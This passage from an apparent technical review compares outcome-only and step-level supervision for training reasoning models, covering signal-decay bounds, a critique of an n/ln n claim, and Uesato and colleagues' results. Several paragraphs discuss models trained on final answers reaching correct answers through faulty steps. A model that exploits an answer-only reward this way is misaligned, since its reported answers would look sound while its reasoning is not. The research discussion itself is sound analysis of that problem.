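ε is the accepted error of the test, and Δ² measures how much the valid and invalid cases differ immediately after step t. η is the share of Δ² that remains after each later step, which is 0.9² = 0.81 in the example. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to evaluate steps up to about 109 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps. Emadi calls this limit the critical horizon.

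A label at an intermediate point restarts the decay. If every step loses the same share of the signal, evenly spaced labels work best. The table applies Emadi's formula to a solution of 100 steps with η = 0.81. The last column shows how many times more data the worst-placed step needs than one with a label immediately after it.

| Intermediate labels | Longest gap | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
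| None | 100 steps | 1.4 billion times |
| 1 | 50 steps | 38,000 times |
| 4 | 20 steps | 68 times |
| 9 | 10 steps | 8 times |

Labelling every tenth step would therefore remove most of the difficulty, which is a reason to score stages of a solution. But the number of labels must still grow almost in proportion to the solution's length.

The bound applies only to tests that use outcomes alone, whereas a real learner also sees the text. If it could recognize the two states in the example, it could measure how often each leads to the other, use the outcomes to learn which final state is good, and work backwards without needing exponentially more data. Real solutions don't have their states marked, so the benefit depends on how well a model recognizes equivalent situations. Emadi's main tests of the decay used artificial chains with a known η, so they don't show how fast the signal fades in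 a language model's reasoning.

A weak signal can also mean that the step has little effect on the answer. In the example, being off track 50 steps before the end lowers the chance of success by only half a percentage point. If right answers are the only goal, training loses little by overlooking such a step. However, in a task where mistakes can't be repaired, an early mistake is fatal but may look unimportant because the policy usually fails later anyway. The early mistake will matter more once the policy gets better at the later steps.

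### The n/log n claim

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that for solutions of n steps, learning from outcomes takes about n/ln n times as many labelled solutions as learning from step labels. That would be 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The claim applies to training a verifier to judge whether a solution reaches the right answer, not to training a policy. It also assumes that different models can give the same answers through different reasoning, which is usually true.

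The ratios 6.7 and 21.7 are calculated by dividing 20 by 3.0 and 100 by 4.6, with the unknown constant in the formula set to 1, so the true ratios could be several times larger or smaller. Guo measured a ratio of 4.8 on MATH for solutions averaging 14.3 steps, where the formula gives 5.4. A ratio of n/3 would fit that measurement equally well, so the measurement can't confirm how the advantage grows with length.

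The proof doesn't support the claim either. In the thesis, the verifier's error after T labelled solutions is at most d · n · ln(T/n) / T with step labels and at least d · n · ln T / T with outcome labels, where d measures the complexity of the models. For T = 10,000 solutions of n = 20 steps, the second bound is about 1.5 times the first, and this ratio shrinks as T grows. The sample counts in the appendix even favour outcome labels slightly. Step labels may well have an advantage about as large as Guo measured, but the n/ln n rule remains unproved.

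### Different tasks and different costs

The results seem to conflict mainly because they concern different tasks.

| Analysis | What has to be learned | Main assumption | Extra data needed with outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A good policy, from fixed data | Good coverage of each step | At most a polynomial factor in the number of steps |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues | A good policy, from its own attempts | Good coverage for the positive result | Exponentially more in one constructed problem |
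| Emadi | Whether one step was valid | Later steps blur the signal, and the test sees only outcomes | Exponentially more with distance from the end |
| Guo | A verifier | Different reasoning can give the same answers | A factor of n/ln n (unproved) |

Emadi argues that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem doesn't apply to long reasoning because coverage becomes exponentially poor. This is right if every distinct text is a separate state. In the two-state example, however, ordinary solutions visit both regularly, so coverage is good and both results hold. Outcomes can then be enough to find a good policy, even though they give almost no information about whether a particular early step was valid.

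Two methods may count as equivalent in theory if their data requirements differ only by a polynomial factor, but one may still need far more data in practice. In Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's bound, the number of solutions n must grow with H³, where H is the number of steps, to guarantee the same accuracy. Going from 10 steps to 100 therefore multiplies the number of solutions that the theorem guarantees to be enough by 1,000, even if coverage stays the same. The increase needed in practice may be much smaller, but even a factor of five would turn 100,000 solutions into 500,000. In Lightman and colleagues' controlled comparison, step labels outperformed final-answer labels at every dataset size, which is consistent with such a difference.

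Whether that factor justifies step labels depends on how much they cost. Checking five times as many answers with a program may cost less than having people grade every step. But the policy also has to generate the extra solutions, which takes a lot of compute when each one is thousands of tokens long.

### Sound reasoning as a separate goal

More data can't help if the outcome label leaves out something the developer wants. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem requires the outcome label to equal the sum of the true step rewards. Suppose a developer wants to deduct 0.2 for every faulty step. A solution that reaches the right answer through two faulty steps should then get 0.6, but a program that checks only the answer gives it 1. Supplying the missing judgement of the reasoning doesn't require a separate label for each step, because a person who read the whole solution and gave it a single score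 of 0.6 would satisfy the theorem's condition.

Two equally accurate policies can earn the same average outcome reward even if one reasons much better. Uesato and colleagues found that accuracy improved in one case without the reasoning becoming sounder. When they took a model trained to imitate human solutions and trained it further on final answers, its final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant change.

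Using the same outcome labels indirectly worked better. One version of the model with five worked examples trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another trained on the solutions that an outcome reward model scored highest. With an outcome reward model choosing among the answers at test time, the first had a trace error of 12.4% and the second 5.5%. The reward model had learned to recognize good steps because they usually accompany right answers on grade-school problems. That link is probably weaker on harder problems, since more than half of the right answers on the hardest part of ProcessBench contained a wrong step.

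Sound reasoning can be useful even when only the final answer matters. Uesato and colleagues let their models decline the 30% of problems where the reward model was least confident. On the remaining problems, the final-answer error fell by a factor of about five for the model trained on human solutions and by a factor of three for the one trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model can judge an answer more reliably when the steps leading to it are sound.
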